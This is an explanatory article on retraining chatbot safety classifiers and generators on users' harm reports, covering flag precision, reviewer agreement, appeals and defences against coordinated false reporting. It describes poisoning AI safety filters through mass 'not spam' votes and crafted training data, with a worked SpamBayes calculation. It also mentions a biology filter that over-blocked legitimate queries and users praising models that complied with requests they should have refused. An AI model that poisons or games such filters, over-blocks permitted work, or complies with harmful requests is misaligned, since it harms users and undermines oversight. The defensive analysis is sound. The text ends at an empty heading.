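# Retraining AI safety systems on users' reports of harmful outputs: what goes wrong and how to guard against it

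## How a user's report reaches the training data

Companies that offer AI chatbots let users report responses they consider harmful. A company can act on a report within that conversation, and can also use it to retrain its safety systems so that the next version avoids or blocks similar responses. Email providers have long used "report spam" clicks similarly, as social platforms have used reports of abuse. Users' reports are valuable because users see far more of a system's output than any hired team could read. But the retrained system determines what users see next, and therefore what they can report. The *retraining loop* is this cycle, in which a deployed system shapes its successor's training data.

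In an invented example, a user asks ChatGPT how to lose weight before a wedding, and the response recommends ten days without food. The user taps the thumbs-down under the message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", as OpenAI's help page on reporting content describes. A user's report that a particular output is harmful is a *flag*. The flag and the conversation go to a reviewer, who judges the response harmful. That verdict becomes a *label* when someone attaches it to the output for use in training. Engineers add the labelled conversation to a large set of others, train a new version of the system, test it and release it. The next user who asks a similar question gets a different response, or a block. The steps between review and release are schematic here because no major provider publishes its internal process in that detail.

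Retraining can change two models. The *generator* is the language model that writes the responses. The *filter* is a classifier, usually much smaller, that blocks or allows prompts and responses. The two are trained differently, and a user's flag provides different information for training each.

### Training a filter and training a generator

A filter gives each text a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. To train it, engineers collect texts labeled 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful. The training program compares the filter's score *p* with the label *y* and adjusts the filter's weights to shrink the gap. The usual measure of the gap is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is near zero when the score matches the label and very large when the score is close to the opposite label. After many rounds of adjustment, the filter can score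 texts it wasn't trained on, and it blocks those that score above a threshold the operator picks.

The filter learns whatever distinguishes the examples labelled harmful from those labelled harmless, whether or not anyone intended it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the moderation classifier that OpenAI built in 2022. It sometimes scored the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate, likely because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were labelled harmful.

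Two measures describe how good a set of flags is. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful outputs that users flag. Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses, and 1,000 are harmful. If users flag 400 responses and 100 of those are harmful, precision is 25% and recall is 10%. The same measures apply to a filter, with blocked outputs in place of flagged ones.

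A generator needs a different kind of signal because it has to produce text, not just sort it. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, describes the common method in its notice on model training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. People cannot rate all the responses that training requires, so developers often train a *reward model* to predict the rating a person would give. The generator then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A user's thumbs-down can enter this process as a low rating. If it does, it influences more than the response the user disliked, because the reward model applies what it has learned to everything the generator writes.

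### Three uses of a flag

A provider can send a flag to a reviewer, turn it into a label for the filter, turn it into a training signal for the generator, or combine these uses. The published documents describe some of these uses much more clearly than others.

Review is the best documented step. In *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI commits to reviewing reports with "a combination of automated systems and a trained team of experts". Users of Google's Gemini chatbot can click "Bad response" and choose "Offensive / Unsafe" as the reason. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, specially trained teams review the feedback together with the associated conversation, sometimes because the law requires it, and Google keeps the material for up to three years. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party record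 of the rules for Claude, lists the thumbs-down button and an email address as the ways to report harmful output.

Google is the most explicit about using feedback to train the filter. It states that feedback data helps it "detect and avoid unsafe requests or responses in the future". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers list "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among the purposes for processing Gemini data, which includes feedback. In *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic reserves the right to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules, on conversations "flagged for safety review". It does not specify whether a user's report is enough to flag a conversation or whether an automated detector has to do so. In the system card (the safety document published with a model) for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI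 reports improving its safety classifier "with new training to address the feedback we've collected", but does not specify whose feedback it was.

*SafeGPT* (2026) describes such a loop more fully, in a proposed design for companies that use language models internally. The system uses user feedback in periodic retraining and prioritizes the cases about which the classifier is least certain. It adjusts thresholds when the filter wrongly catches harmless content, and updates the classifiers when the filter misses harmful content.

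The companies' documents mostly give them permission to train the generator on user feedback. OpenAI lets users opt out of having their conversations used for training, but under its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down still allows it to train on the entire conversation. This appears to cover harm reports too, because in ChatGPT they start with a thumbs-down. When a user gives Anthropic a thumbs rating, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it. Anthropic may also train on feedback from its business products, although it does not train on those customers' data by default. Google describes a more indirect route, in which reviewers check a subset of chats for low-quality, inaccurate or harmful responses and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' later responses.

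These statements cover what the companies may do with a flag, not what they actually do. None of the three companies says in these documents how many flags end up in training, whether a reviewer must confirm a flag first, or how a thumbs-down for harm differs in training from one for a dull answer. The last omission matters because most research on user feedback to language models concerns general thumbs ratings, and its findings may not apply to reports of harm.

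### Reports that the filter was wrong

Users also report the opposite error, when a filter blocks something harmless. OpenAI's Playground, a page where developers try out its models, has a thumbs-down button beside the moderation warning for this purpose. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that these errors occur because the company tunes its moderation to avoid missing harmful content, even if that means flagging some harmless content. In the terms above, the company accepts lower precision in exchange for higher recall.

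Anthropic uses these reverse reports to help adjust the filters on its Claude Fable models. The filters check every request for certain risky uses in cybersecurity, biology and AI development, and often hand a blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* asks users to report wrong blocks and says the reports "help us narrow and improve these safeguards".

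*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such narrowing. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Staff later revised the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology-related handovers to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic invites user feedback, and complaints may well have shown where the rules were too broad, but the company does not describe using complaints as training labels.

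The figure also needs care, because fewer blocks mean fewer errors only to the extent that the requests now allowed through are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, for example, users of its coding tool will see around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of that drop comes from a change of policy, since the company now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

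Users' reports can also change a filter's decisions without any retraining. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the filter for an AI agent fixed and gives it a memory of written rules. Users report both harmful cases the filter allowed and harmless ones it blocked. A language model turns each new report into a general rule, and the filter uses the relevant rules to judge new cases. Rules with little evidence are not used. If *s* reports support a rule and *c* contradict it, the method models the rule's reliability as a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution and uses a low percentile of that distribution as a cautious estimate, instead of the raw success rate. At the 5th percentile, a rule with one supporting report and none against scores about 0.22, while a rule with ten supporting reports and none against scores about 0.76, although both have a raw success rate of 100%.

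In simulated deployments, the method outperformed the unaided filter, and it remained effective when 20% of the reports had the wrong label. But the simulation generated reports only for cases the filter had misjudged, then mislabeled some of those reports. Real users can also complain about decisions the filter got right.

### Why providers want data from real use

A provider can train its filter without user data, on public datasets or invented examples, but the filter may then perform poorly on real prompts. In 2022, OpenAI found that its users' prompts were longer than the texts in public datasets and took different forms, and that models trained on the public data performed poorly on them. Harmful content was also very rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

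They used the existing filter to help choose what people should label. They drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information, and scored the sample with the latest filter. From this pool they took some examples at random, some with a high score for harm, and some with a score near 0.5, where the filter's prediction was least certain. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of selection *active learning*. The random examples kept some of the data representative of actual traffic.

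The team then compared this method with purely random selection. Each version started from 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the current filter scored 500,000 production samples and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the actively selected samples were harmful in some category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. At those rates, finding 100 hateful threats takes roughly 15,000 labels with active selection and more than 300,000 with random selection.

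The finished filter also improved substantially. On self-harm, a model trained on public and synthetic examples had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.086, where 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised the score to 0.621.

The rarity of harmful texts also makes labels harder to check. Almost 97% of texts in the random sample were safe, so an annotator who marked everything safe would agree with an expert nearly all the time. OpenAI's auditors therefore rechecked ten samples in each category that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model had scored as probably harmful. To find more mistakes, the team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. Auditors checked some of the cases where the model's score conflicted with the label. If more than 30% of those they checked were mislabelled, annotators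 relabelled all the conflicting cases.

This selection depended on the deployed filter, not on users' flags. The filter is better at finding more of the content it already scores as likely harmful than at finding harms it scores as safe. Users can identify those missed harms by flagging responses that the filter passed, which is the best argument for using flags in addition to the filter's scores.

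Current systems use the same kinds of data in different proportions. The training data in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) combines human-labelled examples and public datasets with synthetic examples that fill gaps in rare categories. In 2022, OpenAI found that carefully built synthetic examples helped its filter, but a large volume of noisy ones made it worse. Those examples came from GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, so the finding may apply less now.

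Production data is still used for testing and measurement. In the system card for GPT Live, OpenAI describes safety tests built from the recordings of users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. The closest current counterpart to the 2022 selection method comes from Pinterest, which uses it to measure harm. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a model makes widely seen and risky content more likely to enter each day's sample, and a language model labels the sample under written policies. The analysts know the sampling probabilities, so they can correct for the uneven selection by giving an item with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the weight. The result estimates what users saw, "not only what was reported".

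Flags come with no known probabilities of that kind. Users may file them to protect others, to punish an answer they disliked, to get a block lifted, or to silence someone, and how often a flag is right depends on the mix of these aims. Users can also report only what the system has shown them, so its earlier decisions have filtered the evidence of its faults. Retraining on such data can cause *drift*, in which each version moves further in a direction that its predecessor's choices helped to set. The mathematical study of this feedback is called performative prediction. Retraining on flags also encourages *coordinated false reporting*, in which people organise to file untrue reports, or untrue "not harmful" votes, to change what the system blocks. It can also suppress minority views without any organised effort, if enough users sincerely report a smaller group's opinions or ways of speaking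 as harmful.

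## Judging how far a flag can be trusted as a label

A provider that uses flags directly as training labels assumes that flagged outputs are harmful and unflagged ones are not. How wrong this assumption is depends partly on how carefully users flag and partly on how much harmful output there is, which users do not control.

A hypothetical chatbot writes 1,000,000 responses a day, of which 1% are harmful. Users flag 2% of the harmful responses and 0.05% of the harmless ones. They file 200 correct flags (on 10,000 harmful responses) and 495 false ones (on 990,000 harmless responses). Precision is 200 out of 695, or 29%, and recall is 2%. These users are 40 times as likely to flag a harmful response as a harmless one, but false flags still outnumber correct ones because there are 99 harmless responses for every harmful one.

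Flags become worse labels as the system becomes safer, if users' behavior doesn't change. If the provider improves the system until only 0.2% of responses are harmful, and users still flag harmful and harmless responses at the same rates as before, they file 40 correct flags and 499 false ones. Recall is still 2%, but precision drops to about 7%.

If a share *h* of outputs is harmful, and users flag a share *r* of the harmful outputs and a share *f* of the harmless ones, precision is *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*]. To keep precision at 29% after the improvement, users would have to flag only about 0.01% of harmless outputs, down from 0.05%, and they have no particular reason to do that. Their flags might even become less accurate, because a better filter probably removes the most recognisable harm first, and more users may flag a more cautious chatbot's refusals out of annoyance.

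Labelling every unflagged response "not harmful" causes a different problem. Before the improvement, users left 9,800 harmful responses unflagged each day, or 49 for every one they flagged. About 99% of the "not harmful" labels would be correct, but they would train the filter to pass nearly all the harmful responses it was supposed to catch.

### What a flag leaves out

A flag records that someone objected, but often little about why or how strongly. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, compared the reporting tools of large social platforms. The video service Vine had a single report button and did not ask for a reason. YouTube had menus within menus, a field for the moment in the video where the problem appeared, and a 500-character text box. Even the longer forms gave users little room to say how serious the problem was, and no way to mark something as troubling but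 worth keeping. The options reflected how each site preferred to handle complaints. On the photo site Flickr, for example, users could object that a picture had the wrong content rating, but not that it should come down.

Those interfaces have since changed, but the difficulty remains. Gemini's "Offensive / Unsafe" option could cover both a crude joke and advice to take a fatal dose of a medicine.

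Users also may not apply the provider's definition of harm. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people, most of them from marginalised groups, who had recently flagged social media content. All relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's rules. They decided that a post was bad and then looked for the closest category, so a flag marked "harassment" may mean only that no other category fit better.

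Some of the interviewees had flagged posts because friends asked them to. Most looked at the post before deciding, but one said he might flag it "without even checking it". Crawford and Gillespie also list pranks, rivalry between competitors, revenge, bullying and organised campaigns as motives, and note that these are often impossible to tell apart. They describe how several Facebook users flagged a picture of two men kissing, a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised. If Facebook had trained a filter on its first decision, the filter would have learned from a false label that moderation had upheld.

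Better reporting forms might help. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) asked 2,936 people in the United States to flag inappropriate posts, each using one of 54 versions of a form. Participants felt they had more of a voice when the form included a text box, and found the process more transparent when it displayed the platform's rules. Shim and Jhaver also recommend letting users rate the severity of a violation and highlight the offending passage. Their experiment measured how fair the process seemed, not whether the flags became more accurate. But severity ratings and highlighted passages would give reviewers information they otherwise have to guess.

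### Why users stay silent

The absence of a flag is even harder to interpret. Crawford and Gillespie point out that people who see a post and do not report it may approve of it or not care. They may also be offended but not take the trouble to report it, not know that they are expected to, think reporting is useless, or oppose removal on principle.

Several of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees flagged less after platforms ignored their earlier reports. One saw a post claiming that a sexual assault victim was lying and thought it should come down, but did not report it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Another chose carefully what to report because so many earlier flags had achieved nothing. *Shouting into the Void*, a report by the writers' organisation PEN America and the technology nonprofit Meedan, found similar frustration in interviews with nearly two dozen writers,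 journalists, technologists and other experts. They described confusing categories, little room to explain the context, and often no news of the outcome.

This matters for retraining because users' expectations depend on what the provider did before. If a provider dismisses reports of one kind of harm for a year, users may stop filing them. The falling number of flags then looks like progress, and the next training set contains fewer examples of that harm.

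Fear also keeps people from reporting. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees received abusive private messages from the owner of content she had objected to. A chatbot cannot retaliate like this, but its users may still hesitate because a flag can let reviewers read an entire private conversation. Someone who received dangerous advice about a mental health crisis may not want a stranger to read the messages that led up to it.

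These interviews can explain why people don't flag things, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Zhang and colleagues selected people who had flagged something within the past month, so the sample excludes people who never flag.

### How often reports hold up

The best case for trusting flags comes from Yahoo Answers, a site where users asked and answered each other's questions. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) studied 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013. Human inspectors checked reported posts before deleting them. The correlation between the number of reports each user filed and the number the inspectors upheld was 0.80 for reports about questions and 0.92 for reports about answers. The paper concluded that users were generally not abusing the system and that a reported post was very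 likely to break the rules. This result is more impressive because Yahoo did not penalise false reports or limit their number.

The correlation shows that people who filed more reports also tended to have more of them upheld. It doesn't measure precision, the share of reports that were right. If inspectors had upheld exactly one in ten of each person's reports, the correlation would have been a perfect 1.0, but precision would have been only 10%. The study is good evidence that reports carried information about rule-breaking, but weaker evidence about how many were right.

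It also shows that about 40% of the users whose accounts Yahoo suspended had never received a flag. A high number of flags did not reliably identify the worst users either, partly because people who posted more received more flags. The researchers therefore estimated how many upheld flags a user would receive at a given level of activity, and scored users by how far they exceeded that number. Yahoo had suspended 52% of the askers in the top 1% by number of flags, and 64% of those in the top 1% by the adjusted score. A chatbot provider needs a similar correction when it compares topics, because a popular topic will receive more flags even if the responses are no worse.

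More recent figures come from platforms' transparency reports, which count how many reports led to action. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers notices of allegedly illegal content under the European Union's law on online platforms. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers reports made in the messaging app Snapchat. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026) gives figures for its social app in Saudi Arabia.

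| Reports | Period | Number of reports | Actions | Actions per 100 reports | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Facebook users, EU | January–June 2025 | 653,888 | 126,561 | 19 | Meta |
| Facebook "trusted flaggers", EU | January–June 2025 | 401 | 317 | 79 | Meta |
| Snapchat users, worldwide | July–December 2025 | 22,125,467 | 6,858,386 | 31 | Snap |
| Jodel users, Saudi Arabia | July–December 2025 | 7,061,729 | 4,941,831 | 70 | Jodel |

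Trusted flaggers are organisations that national regulators have approved to report illegal content. Their high action rate excludes 339 reports that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action. If all 339 concerned Facebook, the rate would fall to 43%, still more than twice that of ordinary users.

The rates also vary greatly by subject. Snap took about 51 actions for every 100 reports of sexual content, 14 for harassment and bullying, and fewer than one for false information. Even these numbers are approximate, since a user may report a post for one reason and Snap may act on it for another. (A column in Snap's table headed "% of the Total Reports Enforced by Snap" is easy to misread. It gives each category's share of all enforcement actions, so its 61.8% for sexual content does not mean that 61.8% of those reports succeeded.)

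There are several reasons not to treat these action rates as precision. Platforms act when content breaks a rule or a law, so a report of harmful content that breaks neither counts as a failure. Meta counts only removals and access restrictions, so its figure would leave out any milder response. Some services may count several actions after one report, or one action after several reports. People who file legal notices are probably not typical of those who would tap a button in an app.

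The reviewers can also be wrong, and some may be automated. Meta's staff review every legal notice by hand, although they apply the first decision to duplicates. Snap takes a median of about one minute to act on a report, which it attributes partly to better automation. If a classifier makes many of those decisions, the action rate partly measures how often users agree with the classifier. Labels from such decisions would mostly train the next filter to reproduce the classifier's decisions.

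Still, Snap's figures allow a rough check on the invented chatbot. Snap estimates that about 0.01% of views of Snaps and Stories contain content that breaks its rules. At that rate, if users were 40 times as likely to flag harmful content as harmless content, their flags would have a precision of only 0.4%. To reach 31%, they would have to be about 4,500 times as likely. This suggests that real users can be far more selective than those in the example, though the comparison is loose because Snap's reports also concern accounts and its action rate is not precision. Even with users this selective, making the system safer would lower precision. Halving the share of harmful content would reduce it from 31% to about 18%.

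### A private response usually has one viewer

On a social platform, several people can report the same post. According to Social Media Today, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, concerning 30,128 pieces of content, or almost two reports per item. The platform also knows how many people saw each post, so it can tell whether three reports came from an audience of ten or a million.

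A second report can add a lot of information if it is independent of the first. In the invented example, a single flag raises the probability of harm from 1% to 29%. If exactly two people saw the response and both flagged it independently, the probability would be about 94%. The second flag adds little if the second person flagged the response because the first one asked them to.

A chatbot's response normally has one viewer, who also wrote the prompt, so no other user can confirm the complaint and the provider cannot calculate what share of viewers objected. The user may have spent twenty messages steering the model towards the reported response, or may have asked an ordinary question and received something dangerous. A reviewer has to read the conversation to find out which, whereas a hateful public post is often recognisable by itself.

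The only person who sees a harmful output may also be the person who wanted it. If someone asks for a convincing threat to send to a former partner and gets one, they have no reason to flag it, and the former partner never sees the conversation. Flags are therefore better at finding responses that harm or offend the user than responses that help the user harm someone else.

A provider can recover some of the missing corroboration by grouping similar conversations. If 30 unrelated users flag the same kind of advice about fasting, their flags resemble 30 reports on one post, even though each response is worded differently. The provider can also rerun the flagged prompt several times to see how often the model repeats the mistake. A response that appears only once in a hundred attempts can still be harmful, so this test indicates how common the problem is, not whether the user was right.

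### Evidence from chatbot conversations

There is little public evidence on how accurate users' reports of harmful chatbot outputs are. The closest studies concern *implicit feedback*, the praise, corrections and complaints that users write during a conversation. Most of this feedback is about ordinary quality, such as a missing detail or a wrong answer, and it may differ from harm reports in both accuracy and motive.

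Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two large collections of conversations and found the user feedback in them to be a noisy training signal. Users often gave feedback later in a conversation, and it was mostly negative. The prompts that preceded praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples the researchers read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, and sometimes encouraged it to go further. Praise is therefore poor evidence that an output won't harm other people, and a provider that treated it as a "not harmful" label would reward the model for being easy to misuse.

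The researchers also tested whether negative feedback could improve responses. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from the original prompt alone. In one of the collections, an automatic scorer preferred the version written with the complaint 19% of the time when it was not shown the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Training on the rewritten answers improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

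Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the automatic scoring is largely at fault. They asked two models to revise responses that real users had complained about, with and without the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model's success rate rose from 26% to 53%. They then took the cases in which only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to choose the better answer. It picked the corrected one in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

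They also planted errors in good responses and varied how much the simulated user explained. The smaller model repaired 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. Explanations helped considerably more than a bare complaint, which supports adding a text box to the reporting form, at least for errors of this kind.

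The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first filtered the real complaints, keeping only the 47.9% that should apply to every user who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, for example, is expressing a preference rather than identifying a general error. Their figures are also less certain for real conversations than for planted errors, because the model that judged whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. Together, the studies suggest that raw feedback is unreliable as a label but contains information that an automated reviewer may discard.

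### Turning a flag into a label

A provider can review flags to separate the correct ones from the false ones. In the invented example, suppose that a reviewer recognises 90% of harmful responses and wrongly judges 5% of harmless ones to be harmful. When 1% of the chatbot's responses are harmful, the reviewer confirms 180 of the 200 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 88% of the resulting "harmful" labels are right. If the system improves and only 0.2% of its responses are harmful, just 59% of the same reviewer's "harmful" labels are right. Review that was accurate enough before a system improved can therefore be too inaccurate afterwards.

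If a second reviewer must independently agree before a response counts as harmful, the share of harmful labels that are right rises to about 96%, even at the lower rate of harm. However, both reviewers would recognize only 81% of the truly harmful responses. They would disagree on about a tenth of all flags, which the provider can send to a third, more experienced reviewer. Real reviewers will do less well than this, because a response that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the other.

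The reviewers should work *blind*, with neither knowing the other's verdict or whether a user flagged the response. People may lean towards a verdict they have already seen, whether it came from a user, a colleague or a machine. The provider also has to mix unflagged responses into the queue, because otherwise reviewers could infer that every response was flagged. But the user's explanation may point to something a reviewer would miss. One option is to have reviewers record a first verdict blind, then show them the complaint and let them revise it. The provider can keep both verdicts to track how often the complaint changed a reviewer's mind.

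When harm is rare, reviewers can agree often just by chance. Two reviewers who each mark 3% of responses as harmful at random will agree 94% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance, so the two random reviewers would score zero. Liu and colleagues measured kappa on a different task, in which two of them labelled the feedback in about 54 conversations. It was 0.70 for deciding whether a message contained feedback, but 0.60 for sorting it into six classes. Reviewers of harm reports may likewise agree more readily on whether a response is harmful than on the type of harm.

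Some disagreements come from unclear rules, and adding reviewers will not settle them. Crawford and Gillespie describe how social platforms pass such cases from the first reviewer to a policy team. A video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests in 2009, broke YouTube's rules on graphic violence, but YouTube kept the video as newsworthy. Training data should have one label for whether a video is graphic and another for whether it was kept. If the video is labelled only "allowed", a filter may learn that graphic violence is acceptable.

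#### Language models as reviewers

Language models can review far more flags than people can and are useful for sorting them, but letting them dismiss flags without any human check is riskier. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model correctly chose the repaired answer 88% of the time for questions where it could fix the planted error unaided, but only 72% of the time where it had needed the user's help. If this carries over to judging harm, a model closely related to the generator would be least reliable on the failures that the generator cannot recognise.

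What the provider asks the model may matter too. In the experiment with planted errors, a judge that was given an explanation of the error and asked whether a revision fixed it agreed well with human annotators (kappa 0.81). A judge that only had to choose the better of two answers often missed the error. This suggests giving the model the user's specific complaint to check, instead of only asking whether the response is harmful. People can then review a random sample of the flags the model rejected to estimate how many correct ones it is discarding.

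#### Appeals

Even careful review produces wrong verdicts, and appeals can reveal some of them. The European Commission counted 165 million moderation decisions that users had appealed to the platforms under the EU's platform law, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. At Snap, only about 7% of appeals against locked accounts succeeded in the second half of 2025. These figures show that a platform's first verdict cannot safely be assumed correct, but they do not measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, since people choose which decisions to appeal and probably favour those they expect to win.

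Most appeal systems serve the person whose content the platform removed. Shim and Jhaver note that people who flag a post have few or no ways to challenge a decision to leave it up. If a provider corrects its training labels through such appeals, it will correct wrong "harmful" verdicts and leave wrong "not harmful" ones in place. PEN America recommends that users be able to appeal from a page where they can track their reports. Users in the EU also have some recourse outside the platform, as Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

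In a private chatbot conversation, the imbalance would be reversed. No author has an interest in defending the response, so only the user who reported it is likely to appeal. Wrong "harmful" labels would go unchallenged until the retrained filter began blocking harmless requests and other users complained. A provider that lets users appeal rejected flags should therefore also recheck a sample of the flags it accepted.

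#### Keeping the reason with the verdict

A label can also become wrong because the rules change. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts related to hostility between men and women from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. After a policy change, 10,000 of them had a different label, although the posts had not changed.

The moderation system CaseLaw stores each past decision with the original content, the label and a written reason. For each new post, the system retrieves similar past cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. When the policy changes, staff update the stored labels without having to retrain the model. The written reasons do not affect the vote, but auditors can use them to see why a case received its label.

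A provider that retrains its filter on flags can keep the same kind of record. If reviewers note which version of the rules they applied and which passage broke them, staff can later find the verdicts that a revision affects and review only those. If reviewers record only "harmful" or "not harmful", staff would have to reread every case or train the new filter partly on the old policy. Lu and colleagues built their collection to test policy changes, so a typical revision would probably affect fewer than one label in five.

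## Detecting and limiting coordinated false reports

Reviewers can usually correct one mistaken flag, but an organised group can file hundreds, choose outputs that reviewers are likely to misjudge, and try again after each retraining. The group may flag harmless outputs on a subject it wants the filter to block, such as a competitor's product or a political opinion. Or it may vote that harmful outputs are "not harmful" so that the filter lets similar ones through. On a chatbot, these votes would mostly be complaints that the filter had blocked a harmless request.

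Users' complaints can reveal that a safety system is wrongly blocking a harmless topic, but attackers who get it to pass harmful responses have no reason to complain. Getting harmful responses passed can also take fewer votes, because harmful examples are rare. At the rate Markov and colleagues found, a million prompts would contain only about 170 hateful threats. Even if a provider had correctly labelled all 170, attackers could match them with 170 similar prompts falsely labelled "not harmful". A group that wants to block a common topic has to outweigh thousands of harmless examples.

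### Spammers who vote "not spam"

The best evidence that attackers target training data comes from email. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, they made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier this way. Bursztein does not report whether any of these attempts changed what the filter let through.

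An earlier study, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), shows how many accounts can take part. It analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers had taken over users' accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes made the provider mislabel spam as legitimate, so spammers could keep sending from the same IP addresses for longer. The researchers grouped accounts by voting behaviour and found 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

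Even at that low rate, a provider with 100 million legitimate accounts would wrongly suspect 170,000 of them. Ignoring a suspected account's votes is therefore safer than closing the account, especially because many of the accounts that do cast false votes belong to innocent people.

### Mass reporting on social platforms

Meta calls it *mass reporting* when groups file false reports to get people or posts removed. It began developing a policy against the practice in early 2021, and late that year it announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that targeted activists and other critics of the government. Gleicher writes in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that the network filed hundreds of complaints against its targets, and in some cases thousands, most of them from authentic and duplicate accounts.

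Several more cases followed in 2022. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) described a Russian network that repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations. The network had about 200 accounts, which coordinated mainly through a cooking-themed Facebook group with about 50 members (Euronews, 2022). *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) described a much larger network in Indonesia, with about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages. Its members falsely accused people of hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. They sometimes created a fake account in a real person's name, then used it to report that person as the impersonator. Meta's *Q4 2022 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) described a government-linked operation in Bolivia that combined fake accounts with mass reporting to silence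 the opposition.

All these groups wanted removals. Meta does not say that their reports were used as training data, so the cases show that people will organise to file false reports, but not that doing so can change a trained filter. The email cases are more relevant to retraining because the votes supplied training labels. Still, a wrongful takedown can later become a false training label, as could have happened with the *EastEnders* picture.

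The newest of these reports, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), covers fraud, covert influence operations, terrorist organisations, spyware companies and misuse of AI, but has no section on mass reporting. This is weak evidence that the practice has declined, since Meta has described these reports as a selection of notable cases. The report does show how easily accounts can now be mass-produced. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that one operation had created in Pakistan, probably to keep until someone needed accounts that looked established. Meta does not connect these accounts to false reports.

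### Why a small share can be enough

A few training examples can mislead a filter. In the 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter at the time, by sending it messages stuffed with ordinary words. When these made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

SpamBayes gave each word a score based on how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *l* the share of legitimate messages that do, the basic score is *s* / (*s* + *l*). Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09, which suggests legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages containing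 the word, the score rises to about 0.68. Those messages make up only about 1% of the training set, but they are 101 of the 156 messages that contain the word.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the others combined. They were also correctly labeled as spam, so the attack did not depend on false reports. Modern filters judge words in context and wouldn't fail in quite the same way. But they can also have few training examples on a particular subject, and attackers can then supply a large share of what the filter learns about it.

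#### A worked example

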